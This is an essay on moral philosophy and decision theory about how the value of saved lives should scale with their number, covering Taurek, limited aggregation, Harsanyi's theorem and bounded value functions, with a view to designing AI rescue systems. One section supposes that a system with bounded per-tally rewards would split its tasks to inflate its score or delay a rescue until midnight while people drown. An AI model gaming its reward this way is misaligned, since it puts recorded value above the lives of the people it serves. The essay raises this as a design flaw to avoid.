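The philosopher John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that five deaths are worse than one. He imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person, who needed all of it, or five people, who each needed a fifth. He concluded that the numbers in themselves gave him no reason to save the five.

Taurek first supposes that the one person is David, whom he knows and likes. He thinks it would be permissible to give David the drug, and suspects that many readers will agree. But if five deaths were so much worse that any impartial person would have a duty to prevent them, merely liking David could not cancel that duty, just as it could not cancel a contractual duty to deliver the drug to the five, or an army doctor's duty to give it to five of his country's soldiers. So either it is wrong to save David, or there was never a duty to save the five.

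Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David. If someone told David that he ought to give it up because five deaths would be worse than his, he could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and each of the others could say the same about theirs, but no one person would suffer all five deaths. If David may keep the drug for himself, Taurek sees no reason why another owner may not give it to him.

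If Taurek had no special concern for anyone involved, he would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance. The philosopher John Sanders applies the same reasoning to a choice between one person and ten billion, and the answer is still to toss a coin.

A critic can agree about David and still want to save the greater number in other cases. Perhaps people are permitted to favour their friends even when the result is worse overall. A rescue system has no friends, so this permission would not apply to it. David's question is harder to answer. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for somebody, Taurek has a strong case. But we often compare outcomes without looking for one person who experiences the difference, as when we say that an epidemic was worse than an accident.

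Taurek's view would justify a completely flat response to numbers, but not the concave curves that researchers usually find, since it gives no reason to value ten lives more than one. In the flood, a system that followed this view would toss a coin to choose between the village and the town, which saves 5,050 people on average instead of 10,000. Few judges seem to think this way. Most of the students who ranked three treatments for a single grant ranked them by the number of lives saved.

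### Deaths against headaches

Doubts about adding up harms are more persuasive when the harms differ greatly in size. In an example from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that very many people are enjoying. It seems right to help Jones however many people are watching. One explanation is that we should compare people one at a time, and no single viewer has nearly as much at stake as Jones.

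Derek Parfit suggested that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers. He supported this with a case in which we can give either five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer or fifty more years to one adult. If we compare people one at a time, we should help the adult, which seems clearly wrong. Giving priority to the worse off supports helping the children instead. But if that priority has a finite weight, a large enough number of viewers would still outweigh Jones.

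Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a compromise. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. His principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", produces both answers. It discards any claim to help that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side, adds up the rest, giving stronger claims more weight, and favours the side with the larger total.

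Tomlin (2017) calls views of this kind "limited aggregation". Mann (2026) calls the approach the Relevance View and describes it as a middle ground between adding everything up and adding nothing. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, uses sympathy to decide which claims are relevant. When another person's life is at stake, we can sympathise with someone who wants to avoid paraplegia, but hardly with someone who wants to be rid of a headache.

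Yudkowsky posed a more extreme case in October 2007. He asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. That number is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. If harms add up across people, the specks are worse.

A ceiling on total utility does not change this answer. A function such as 1 − e^(−*T*/1,000) always rises with the total harm *T*, so it ranks any two certain outcomes just as *T* does. Making torture worse than any number of specks requires a separate ceiling for each kind of harm. For example, if a death has a badness of 100 and *N* headaches have a badness of 50(1 − e^(−*N*/1,000,000)), no number of headaches can be as bad as a death.

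| How harms combine | One death against any number of headaches | Torture against any number of specks | 10,000 deaths against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harms add up | Enough headaches are worse | Enough specks are worse | 100 times as bad |
| One ceiling on the total | Enough headaches are worse | Enough specks are worse | Less than 100 times as bad |
| A low ceiling for each minor harm | The death is worse | The torture is worse | Depends on the function for deaths |
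| Limited aggregation | Prevent the death | Prevent the torture | 100 times the total claim |
| Comparing people one at a time | Prevent the death | Prevent the torture | No difference |

Someone who identifies values with choices could adopt a separate ceiling for each kind of harm because such ceilings fit what people choose. Someone who thinks further harms of the same kind really matter less has to explain why, since the millionth headache hurts as much as the first. Both have to say what counts as a kind of harm. If headaches at the front, side and back of the head each had a ceiling of 50, together they could reach 150 and outweigh a death, even if 50 was too low to do so.

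Limited aggregation avoids that problem, but it does not support a weak response to the number of deaths. Everyone in the flood would die without help, so their claims are equally strong and all of them count. The town's claims add up to a hundred times the village's, as they do under the linear function. Limited aggregation therefore gives someone who would save one life rather than cure a million headaches no reason to treat 10,000 deaths as only twice as bad as 100.

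### Small steps from death to a headache

The best-known argument against giving death this kind of priority proceeds by small steps. A slightly milder injury to many more people would be worse than one death, and a still milder injury to many more people again would be worse than that. If the steps continue down to a mild headache, and if "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

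Suppose death has a severity of 100 and a mild headache 0.001. If each harm is 20 per cent milder than the one before, the chain takes 52 steps. If ten times as many people suffer at each step, it ends with 10⁵² headaches. Under a linear function with the same severities, slightly more than 100,000 headaches would outweigh one death. The argument works with any finite number of steps, but it would fail if each step covered only half the remaining distance to a headache, because the chain would never reach one.

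If each harm has a separate ceiling, at least one step must fail, because at some point a large enough group with one injury will be worse off in total than any number of people with the next milder one. If the ceilings fall gradually, this happens only when the first group is very large, which makes the failure easier to accept.

Under limited aggregation, each step in a chain of comparisons can hold without the conclusion following. Suppose a death has a strength of 100, losing a hand 25 and breaking a finger 6, and a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. Five lost hands then outweigh one death, by 125 to 100, and 21 broken fingers outweigh five lost hands, by 126 to 125. But the death outweighs the 21 broken fingers, because 6 is less than a fifth of 100 and so the fingers don't count against it.

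These preferences form a cycle, so no value function can represent them. Each of the three values would have to be larger than the next, and the last larger than the first. A reward model that scored each outcome separately would get at least one of the choices wrong. A system that followed limited aggregation would have to look at all the available options before deciding which harms to count.

Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes a further problem, which Joe Horton raised. On some versions of the view, a losing group can become the winner even though the other group has gained more. With the same strengths, five broken fingers outweigh one lost hand by 30 to 25. Suppose we add one person facing death to each side, and a sixth broken finger to the first. The fingers no longer count against a death, but the hand still does, so the second side wins by 125 to 100.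 Horton argues that versions that avoid this result have another odd one, in which two losing groups combined can beat two winning groups combined. Hart argues that the dilemma is not fatal.

Ignoring numbers can also leave everyone worse off when decisions are repeated. Parfit considered the rule that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute. Imagine a community of just over a million people who apply the rule once for each member. Everyone gains a year, but they would have gained about two years if the community had given everyone else a minute each time.

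One could keep the rule for single choices and drop it for repeated ones, but an extra minute is worth the same whether people receive it once or a million times. This objection matters for software, which may make the same kind of decision many times.

### Whether large numbers discredit intuitions

People who think harms add up often explain the opposing intuitions as a failure to grasp large numbers. We respond in much the same way to a million headaches as to a billion or any larger number, although the differences are immense, so they argue that such responses are not evidence about value.

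The argument is a reasonable warning about dust specks, since nobody can imagine 3↑↑↑3 people. But someone who thinks no number of headaches can outweigh a death should respond the same way to a million headaches as to a billion. Responding the same way is a mistake only if the number should matter, which is in dispute.

Smaller numbers would make a better test. With the strengths above, 17 broken fingers outweigh a death if all harms add up, by 102 to 100. Researchers could ask people what strengths they would give the two harms, and then ask them to choose between one death and the number of broken fingers that should outweigh it. If people still refused to let someone die to prevent a few dozen or a few hundred broken fingers, the size of the number would not explain their refusal well. They might have given a broken finger too high a strength, so researchers would have to check that as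 well.

The response to deaths is also weak when the numbers are small. Participants who imagined being a British minister allotted less than twice as much money to save 32 people as to save one. They surely understood the difference between one and 32, but they may not have known how much it should change a budget.

Another argument replaces large numbers with small risks. People with headaches drive to a pharmacy, although every trip carries a tiny chance of a fatal accident. If the chance is one in ten million and ten million people make the trip, one will die on average. Few of us think they should all stay at home. Defenders of limited aggregation can reply that each driver accepts the risk for their own benefit, whereas Jones would suffer for other people's. That is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it concerns fairness to Jones, not the total harm.

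### Limits on feeling, attention and duty

A judge's answers can level off as the number of victims grows, even if the judge thinks that value does not. Dickert and colleagues point out that nobody can feel limitless compassion. Attention is also limited, so someone who reads about a thousand deaths cannot think about each person for as long as someone who reads about one. The judge's limited compassion and attention do not limit how bad the deaths are.

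Duties can have limits for better reasons. Yudkowsky considers whether a person who saves one life and a person who saves the world have both done their duty, with the second not billions of times as virtuous as the first. He rejects any limit on duty where lives are at stake, and holds that we must save as many as we can. But one can accept his linear value function without accepting his demanding view of duty. A donor who has already given away a fifth of her income may have no obligation to give more, although the next life she could save matters as much as the last one she saved.

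Researchers who want a value function should therefore ask judges how bad an outcome is, not how upset they feel or how much they ought to do about it. Ratings of praise and obligation may level off for good reasons as the number of victims grows, but a system that learned the value of lives from them would wrongly give less value to each additional life.

A limit on human duty also does not obviously apply to a machine, because the limit is justified partly by people having their own lives to lead. Designers may want to stop a rescue system from spending the whole national budget, but they can do that by limiting its authority. If they instead made each additional life count for less, the system would also make worse choices within its budget.

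### Tests for telling errors from values

Designers can test each pattern in people's judgements by changing something that should not matter if the pattern reflects a value.

In joint evaluation, researchers show judges the cases side by side and check whether the pattern remains. The numbers saved need to differ by more than three, the difference in Vienna. A choice between saving 102 of 115 people and saving 150 of 247 would show whether people were willing to give up 48 lives to save a higher proportion.

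**Regrouping.** The researchers describe the same 10,000 deaths as one disaster, as a hundred disasters of 100 deaths each, or as about 27 deaths a day for a year. A judge who cares about the people who die should give the same answer for the total each time. If the answers differ, the judge can say whether a large disaster does further harm, such as destroying a town.

**Irrelevant background numbers.** Researchers keep the number of people a rescue would save the same and change a number the rescue cannot affect. Dickert and colleagues cite evidence that people respond more to the number who have already died than to the number at risk. No rescue can help the dead, but people may take the death toll as a sign of how serious the crisis is. Stating the severity separately would remove that reason for responding to the death toll.

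The same test could show whether a preference for higher proportions comes from concern for groups. Half the judges would read about people on one island and the other half about patients scattered across a country. If the proportion mattered only for the island, judges would probably be thinking about the survival of a community. If it mattered equally for the scattered patients, judges would more likely be using it as a substitute for a number they found hard to judge.

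To prompt reflection, researchers show judges that their general rule conflicts with their choice, and let them change either, both or neither. The researchers must not suggest which one is wrong, because people who have just read about scope insensitivity will know which answer the researchers expect.

| Pattern | Side by side | Regrouping | Background numbers | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
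| Value rises slowly with numbers | Partly survives (elasticity up from 0.33 to 0.59) | Fails for the perceived size of wars | Little direct evidence | Doubtful: most people in Vienna chose the linear programme |
| Higher proportions count for more | Mixed | Little direct evidence | Fails in the ratings of refugee camps | Survives in the studies that Dickert and colleagues cite |
| Help falls as numbers rise | Almost disappears | Fails when the children are one family | Little direct evidence | Fails: nobody in Vienna chose it |
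| Death outweighs any number of headaches | Survives | Fails in Parfit's repeated choices | Little direct evidence | Philosophers disagree |

Compassion fade is the hardest of these patterns to defend, and there is no good reason to train it into a system. Value rises faster with numbers when people can compare cases, so at least part of the weak response is an error. But an elasticity of 0.59 is still well below 1, and the figure comes from programmes with many kinds of benefit, so we cannot infer from it what people would think about deaths alone.

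The preference for higher proportions is harder to classify. Dickert and colleagues report that people do not seem to change their minds when someone points out that a higher proportion can mean fewer lives. These people may have a reason that researchers have not asked about, or they may find proportions easier to think about even after the explanation. Until someone runs the island test, a designer could give weight to a group's survival when the victims form a real group, and ignore proportions otherwise.

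People still give a death priority over headaches when they compare the two directly, as they must to answer the question. Voorhoeve reports a survey in which a substantial majority agreed both that many serious injuries can outweigh a death and that trivial harms cannot. There is little other research, and the arguments from small steps and repeated choices are serious objections. But designers can correct the weak response to numbers of deaths without settling these objections first. A system could count equal harms in proportion to their number and still follow a separate rule against letting anyone die to relieve headaches.

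## Linear, concave and bounded value

The best-known formal argument for a linear value function is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It starts from how we should treat risks to other people, not from feelings about large numbers, so it also shows what designers give up if they choose a nonlinear function.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) state the theorem in terms of prospects, which are possible outcomes with probabilities attached. The theorem has three main premises.

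1. What is good for each person obeys expected utility theory, so some utility function ranks prospects for that person by their expected utility.
2. The moral ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

The third premise is called Ex-Ante Pareto because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Together, the premises imply that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also lists the premise that every combination of individual utilities is possible, which Harsanyi at first used without stating. In a rescue, this premise means that any group of the people at risk could be the survivors.

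The theorem does not make the weights equal. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that it could do so only if the units of people's utility scales had a meaning of their own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

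For equal victims the argument is short. Let *v*(*N*) be the value of saving *N* people, with *v*(0) = 0, and imagine *N* people who will die without help. One plan is certain to save one of them, chosen at random. Another has a 1 in *N* chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. Either way each person has a 1 in *N* chance of living, so the plans are equally good for everyone, and by the third premise they are equally good morally. The second premise then gives

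*v*(1) = (1/*N*) *v*(*N*), and therefore *v*(*N*) = *N* *v*(1).

The theorem requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to artificial agents, notes that it fails when people use their own subjective probabilities. For example, villagers who disagree about whether a dam will hold might all favour the same plan for incompatible reasons. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the third premise need not hold exactly, because small violations of it still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

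### A choice that is worse for everyone

Suppose 100 people are at risk. Option A is certain to save 36 of them, chosen by lot. Option B has a 40 per cent chance of saving all 100 and otherwise saves nobody. If the value of an outcome is the square root of the number saved, A is worth √36 = 6 and B is worth 0.4 × √100 = 4, so the system chooses A. But each person has a 36 per cent chance of living under A and a 40 per cent chance under B, so this choice is worse for all 100.

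It would keep choosing the certain rescue until that rescue saved only 17 people. The table gives the smallest certain rescue that each function from the flood example ranks above a 40 per cent chance of saving everyone.

| Function | 100 people at risk | 10,000 people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 41 | 4,001 |
| √*N* | 17 | 1,601 |
| ln(1 + *N*) | 6 | 39 |
| 1 − e^(−*N*/1,000) | 39 | 511 |

With 10,000 people at risk, a system using the logarithm would cut each person's chance of living from 40 per cent to 0.39 per cent to be sure of saving someone. The bounded function reduces people's chances of living only slightly in the smaller emergency, where it is almost linear, but greatly in the larger one.

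The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses proposals for an AI that would act on the combined preferences of humanity. It argues that any method of combining them other than adding up utilities can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone.

The example depends on officials choosing the 36 people by lot. If they have already written down the 36 names, option A is much better for those 36 and worse for the other 64, and Ex-Ante Pareto does not settle the matter. But a value function that depends only on the number of survivors gives the same result in both cases. A designer who wants the system to choose B when officials draw lots must accept that it will also choose B when the names are already listed, or else give it information beyond the number of survivors.

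Harsanyi's second argument leads to the same answer. He proposed that we rank prospects as a rational and sympathetic observer would if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. She would choose B because it gives her a better chance of living.

### Diamond's fairness objection

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Bob, who will each die without it. The doctor can give the dose to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Exactly one patient lives in either case. If "Ann lives" and "Bob lives" are equally good outcomes, expected utility theory implies that an even chance of each is exactly as good as either of them, so tossing the coin is no better than giving the dose to Ann. Most people think it is better,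 because it gives Bob a chance.

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes Harsanyi's 1975 reply that when we act for society we must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in our private affairs. Amartya Sen answered that he did not see why a higher standard should include the disputed axiom. The paper also objects that people are usually more careful when acting for others than for themselves, whereas Harsanyi's premises forbid society to be more risk-averse than its members. This objection sounds less reasonable in the case of the 100 people, where extra care on their behalf means choosing option A and lowering everyone's chance of survival.

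*Rational Bargaining* (2026) offers a better reply. A lottery may appeal to people because they care about procedures, because whoever decides might be biased, or because something has to break a tie. We can rule out the last reason by adding a risk to the lottery. Suppose the doctor has one dose for two patients, and the device that tosses the coin destroys the dose with probability *c*. How large a *c* should the doctor accept? At 10 per cent, one more patient dies in every ten such cases, on average. Someone who would accept no risk probably values the coin only as a tie-breaker. I suspect many people would accept a small risk, in which case fairness has some value to them, which can be measured in lives.

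The description of an outcome can include whether people had a fair chance. "Bob dies after a fair draw" and "Bob dies without having had a chance" are then different outcomes, and a system can rate the second as worse. Ralph Keeney and Robert Winkler's 1985 paper *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* builds a utility model that accounts separately for the number of deaths, the fairness of the process and the fairness of the result. Such a model can still count deaths linearly.

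Diamond's objection does not support valuing outcomes by the square root of the number of survivors rather than by the number itself. Either way, the system is indifferent to whether a coin toss decides which patient is saved, because one patient survives in both cases.

### Levels of well-being and numbers of people

Sen raised another difficulty. Harsanyi's utilities represent how each person should rank prospects, and they need not rise in proportion to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 units and another with none have 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that the theorem then supports prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

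Prioritarian value is still linear in the number of victims. If a thousand people would each be saved from death and have the same level of well-being, saving each one adds the same amount of utility. Prioritarians and utilitarians can disagree about whether to help the sick or the healthy and still agree that saving 10,000 such people is worth a hundred times as much as saving 100.

The two kinds of curvature are easy to confuse when reading surveys. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The outcomes were based on descriptions of five lives, ranging from very good to very hard. In some questions participants chose a medical treatment for themselves. In others they chose between a policy that gave everyone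 the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off, without knowing which group they would be in.

When questions involving death were excluded, 79 per cent of participants were averse to risk for themselves and 87 per cent were averse to inequality in society. When choosing a treatment, the median participant weighted a fall to the next life down 2.2 times as heavily as a rise to the next life up. The ratio was 4 when choosing a policy, and about 31 when the policy's worst outcome was death. A ratio of 31 implies that the median participant would let at most about 3 per cent of people die to move everyone else from the hardest of the five lives to the next one up. Political views made no noticeable difference.

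Cooper and colleagues also calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone in the UK had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, which had a mean of 7.45 out of 10. Participants' policy choices gave 5.69 or 6.53, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. Some of the gap between these figures and the mean probably comes from people exaggerating small probabilities. A standard correction for this reduced the largest gap in any of the estimates from 1.76 points to 0.74.

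These curves assign value to how well people live. The study never varied how many people a policy affected, so it offers no evidence that the ten-thousandth victim counts for less than the first. The study does bear on Harsanyi's premises. His theorem links attitudes towards inequality with attitudes towards risk, but 73 per cent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. They may have regarded inequality as bad in itself, or felt they should be more careful with other people's lives than with their own.

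### Lives saved and deaths

A concave function makes a system risk-averse when it counts lives saved and risk-seeking when it counts deaths. If the badness of *D* deaths is √*D*, as in the example of the derailed train, 100 certain deaths have a badness of 10, and a 50 per cent chance of 300 deaths has an expected badness of 0.5 × √300, or 8.7. The system takes the gamble, and on average 150 people die instead of 100. To avoid the 100 certain deaths, it would accept a 50 per cent chance of any number of deaths below 400.

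A concave curve leads to opposite choices in the same emergency, depending on whether designers apply it to survivors or to victims. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. When Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent of participants chose the certain programme. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

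A square-root function matches the majority choice under both descriptions. For lives saved, the certain programme is worth √200 = 14.1 and the gamble √600 / 3 = 8.2. For deaths, the certain programme has a badness of √400 = 20 and the gamble 2/3 × √600 = 16.3. A linear function rates the programmes as equal under both descriptions. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, report a later version of the question by James Druckman that mentioned both the deaths and the survivors. In it, 43 per cent chose the certain programme, about midway between his results for the two one-sided versions. So a designer who fits a curve to such data must also decide which description to use, and I see no principled way to choose.

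Many people would say that an enormous disaster deserves more attention than its average death toll suggests. That view requires the opposite curve, in which each further death adds more badness than the one before. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the narrower spread of possible death tolls when the average is the same, and catastrophe acceptance as preferring the wider one. If badness is *D*^*γ*, a *γ* above 1 gives aversion and a *γ* below 1 gives acceptance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described three hypothetical threats that each kill 200 people on average.

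| Threat | √*D* | *D* | *D*^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths for certain | 14.1 | 200 | 577 |
| 50 per cent chance of 400 deaths | 10 | 200 | 663 |
| One in a million chance of 200 million deaths | 0.014 | 200 | 9,146 |

Sunstein would deal with the third threat first, because losing 200 million people would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200. He also worried that the public might put it last. A system trained to reproduce numbing would also put it last. With a square-root value function, it would treat the third threat as a thousandth as bad as the first.

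The surveys mostly support his worry. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made choices about risks to lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. Of 222 people asked about 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground, 67 per cent thought the deaths would be worse in separate accidents and 20 per cent thought they would be worse in a single accident. One of the numerical estimates of *γ*, from a study of road accidents, was 0.84.

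That estimate may not apply to disasters, since the questions concerned between one and six deaths a year. There is also some evidence that participants were judging officials as well as outcomes. In one of Rheinberger's studies, they said that planners should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but that rare large ones were a matter of chance. The type of hazard probably matters too. A Japanese study of nuclear and fossil-fuel power found catastrophe aversion, as did a small survey of French public administrators, though some of their answers may have reflected the rules of their jobs.

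Sometimes there are good reasons to care whether people die together. Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which. Each person's risk is the same however they divide themselves up, but if they fly together, nobody will be left to grieve for the others. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, fly separately so that one crash cannot kill them both and disrupt the government. Grief and continuity of government can have their own terms in a value function, as the survival of a language could in the island example, so neither is a reason to make the term for deaths nonlinear.

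### Fair risks and large accidents

Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that a utility function over the number of deaths must be risk prone if it favours fairness, in the sense of an equal spread of risk. A risk-prone function favours a gamble over the certainty of its average number of deaths, so it conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

For example, suppose Ann has a 20 per cent risk of dying and Bob has none. If each instead had an independent 10 per cent risk, the average number of deaths would still be 0.2.

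| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Equal risks | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Sharing the risk creates a small chance that both die. If *b*₁ is the badness of one death and *b*₂ the badness of two, the equal arrangement is better only if 0.18*b*₁ + 0.01*b*₂ < 0.20*b*₁. This simplifies to *b*₂ < 2*b*₁, so the second death must count for less than the first. Keeney's *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, from the same year, identifies which functions fit various attitudes to fairness.

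The reason for preferring the equal arrangement is that Ann should not bear all the risk. This has nothing to do with the value of a second death, so it is not a moral argument for numbing, though it may look like one at first. A function that depends only on the number of deaths can represent this concern about Ann only through its curvature.

An experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin shows how badly this can mislead a researcher. They told 53 people that 100 islanders, half from the north and half from the south, might catch a fatal disease, and that serum was scarce. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 per cent risk of death, while giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5 per cent risk and the southerners with 15 per cent. Ten people would die on average in either case. All but one participant chose equal doses, and people almost always preferred the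 option they thought fairer.

These choices technically count as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses spread the possible death toll more widely. The difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths against 2.96, and nobody was choosing on that basis. But a researcher who recorded only the numbers of deaths would still have 52 choices in favour of a concave curve.

Direct tests of Keeney's trade-off have given conflicting results. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports a survey by Max Hammerton and colleagues, who asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group to die for certain or for each member to face an independent risk. In a group of 100, each member's risk would be 1 per cent. Both options then average one death, but the independent risks carry about a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 participants, 100 chose the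 certain death, as catastrophe aversion implies. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks.

Keeney assumed that people's deaths are independent of one another. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) points out that this limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, in which many people die of the same cause, and works out when the conflict between risk equity and catastrophe aversion remains. Dependence can remove the conflict. Suppose a flood has a 10 per cent chance of reaching Ann's side of the river and a 10 per cent chance of reaching Bob's, but can never reach both. Ann and Bob then face equal risks, and they cannot both die.

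### A ceiling on the value of rescues

The bounded function from the flood example is 1 − e^(−*N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of people saved and *K* determines how soon the curve flattens. The value of one more small rescue is proportional to e^(−*N*/*K*), so after 5*K* people have been saved, it is e^(−5), or about 1/148, of its initial value.

With *K* = 1,000, a system that has saved 5,000 people is within 0.0067 of the ceiling, so saving any number of others would add less value than saving the first seven people did. If its designers gave a row of houses the same value as those seven lives, the system would now send its crews to protect the houses even if everyone else on Earth were in danger.

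Choices between rescues are a different matter, because

1 − e^(−(*B* + *N*)/*K*) = (1 − e^(−*B*/*K*)) + e^(−*B*/*K*) (1 − e^(−*N*/*K*)),

where *B* is the number of people already saved. The first term is the same whatever the system does next, and the factor e^(−*B*/*K*) shrinks every later rescue equally. So earlier rescues do not change how the system ranks one rescue against another, even when the outcomes are uncertain. They change only how rescues compare with everything else.

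With the square root, unlike an exponential function, earlier rescues also affect choices between lives. In the example with 100 people at risk, the system chose the 36 certain survivors over the 40 per cent chance. If its tally already contains 105 people from earlier operations, it chooses the 40 per cent chance, because the curve is straighter further up, even though nothing about the 100 people has changed. Rheinberger and Treich call the general problem non-separability, meaning that the welfare of people whom a decision does not affect can still alter which decision is best. They find it in the welfare functions that respond to catastrophes, and report that many scholars see it as a defect.

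### Decision, day or world

Someone therefore has to decide when the tally starts again from zero. With *K* = 1,000, ten decisions that each save 500 people are worth 3.93 in total if each has its own tally, but 0.99 if they share one. An operator could nearly quadruple the recorded value of a day's work by entering it as ten decisions instead of one, and a system that could divide up its own tasks might learn to do the same.

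A daily tally can also give the system a reason to delay a rescue. Suppose it has saved 5,000 people by late evening, ten more are stranded on a roof, and no other rescues are expected the next day. Saving all ten before midnight is worth 0.00007, while saving just one of them after midnight is worth 0.0010, about 15 times as much. The system would therefore wait until midnight to send a boat, even if nine of the ten drowned in the meantime.

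A single tally for the whole world avoids these tricks, but it makes the value of saving someone depend on lives that seem irrelevant. To value saving the ten people on the roof, the system would need data on how many people rescuers had saved in other countries and centuries. Parfit objected similarly to the view that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, yet Egyptology is surely irrelevant to their decision.

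The size of *K* matters a great deal. If *K* is 1,000 for the whole of history, past rescues used up nearly all the value long ago. A *K* of a trillion makes the curve practically straight over any ordinary rescue, as the logarithm of the world's population is, so it cannot justify the weak response to numbers that people show in experiments.

### Variable-value theories

Philosophers have developed bounded views in some detail, though mostly for a different question, namely how good it is for more people to exist. Thomas Hurka in 1983 and Yew-Kwang Ng in 1989 explored what are now called variable-value theories. A simple version gives a population of *n* people with average well-being *a* the value

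*a* × *K*(1 − e^(−*n*/*K*)).

When *n* is small, this is close to total well-being. When *n* is very large, it is close to a constant times the average.

Such theories avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a sufficiently huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. If *K* is 10 billion, ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total value of about 632 billion. The value of a population with a well-being of 1 each can never exceed 10 billion, however many people it has. If one simply added up well-being, slightly more than a trillion people at 1 would be better than the ten billion at 100.

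The theory does not support applying this curve to rescues. People who die in a flood have still lived, so they belong to the population whether or not anyone saves them. If each of *N* victims gains *g* units of well-being by surviving, the population size *n* stays the same and average well-being rises by *gN*/*n*. Leaving aside children born later, the gain in value is exactly proportional to *N*. One can therefore hold that each additional person created adds less value and still count victims linearly.

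Even for creating people, the curve may make less difference than it seems. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider what happens when a large background population exists that our choices cannot affect. They show that average and variable-value theories then come to rank options almost as an additive theory would. The average view is the easiest case. Adding *m* people with well-being *w* to a background of *n* people with average *a* changes the average by

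*m*(*w* − *a*) / (*n* + *m*).

If *n* is 100 billion, adding 10,000 people changes the average 99.99999 times as much as adding 100. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this near-proportionality to matter in practice. The Egyptians' well-being still affects the result through the background average, *a*, and adding a person whose well-being is below *a* makes the result worse.

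If the value of lives saved approaches its ceiling exponentially, the curve does not straighten out in this way, because each additional thousand rescues reduces its slope by the same proportion, however many people have already been counted.

### Separate limits for goods and harms

If a system with a bounded value function can cause harm as well as good, its designers must decide whether to subtract the harms from the goods and then apply the limit, or to limit each separately and then subtract. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this choice in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future could be.

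Suppose a system has saved 10,000 people and then causes 1,000 deaths, again with *K* = 1,000. With a shared limit, its score falls from 0.99995 to 0.99988. Because it has already saved so many people, killing a thousand barely lowers its score. With separate limits, the deaths subtract 0.63, about 8,000 times as much.

Separate limits are clearly safer here, but if goods have a ceiling of 1, harms have no ceiling, and each death the system causes subtracts 0.001, then 1,000 such deaths outweigh any number of lives saved. Capping harms too brings back the recklessness of concave badness, since a system that has already done great harm loses little value by doing more. Either way, the result depends on what counts as a harm. If ten people die because a boat set out too late, one designer will record ten deaths and another will record ten rescues that did not happen. A linear function with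 equal weights ranks the options the same way under both records, but a function with separate limits may not.

### Lexical rankings

A designer who wants no number of headaches to outweigh a death can use a lexical ranking instead of a ceiling. The system compares two options by deaths first, and by headaches only if the deaths are equal. Deaths can still count linearly. Unlike limited aggregation, a lexical ranking never produces cycles.

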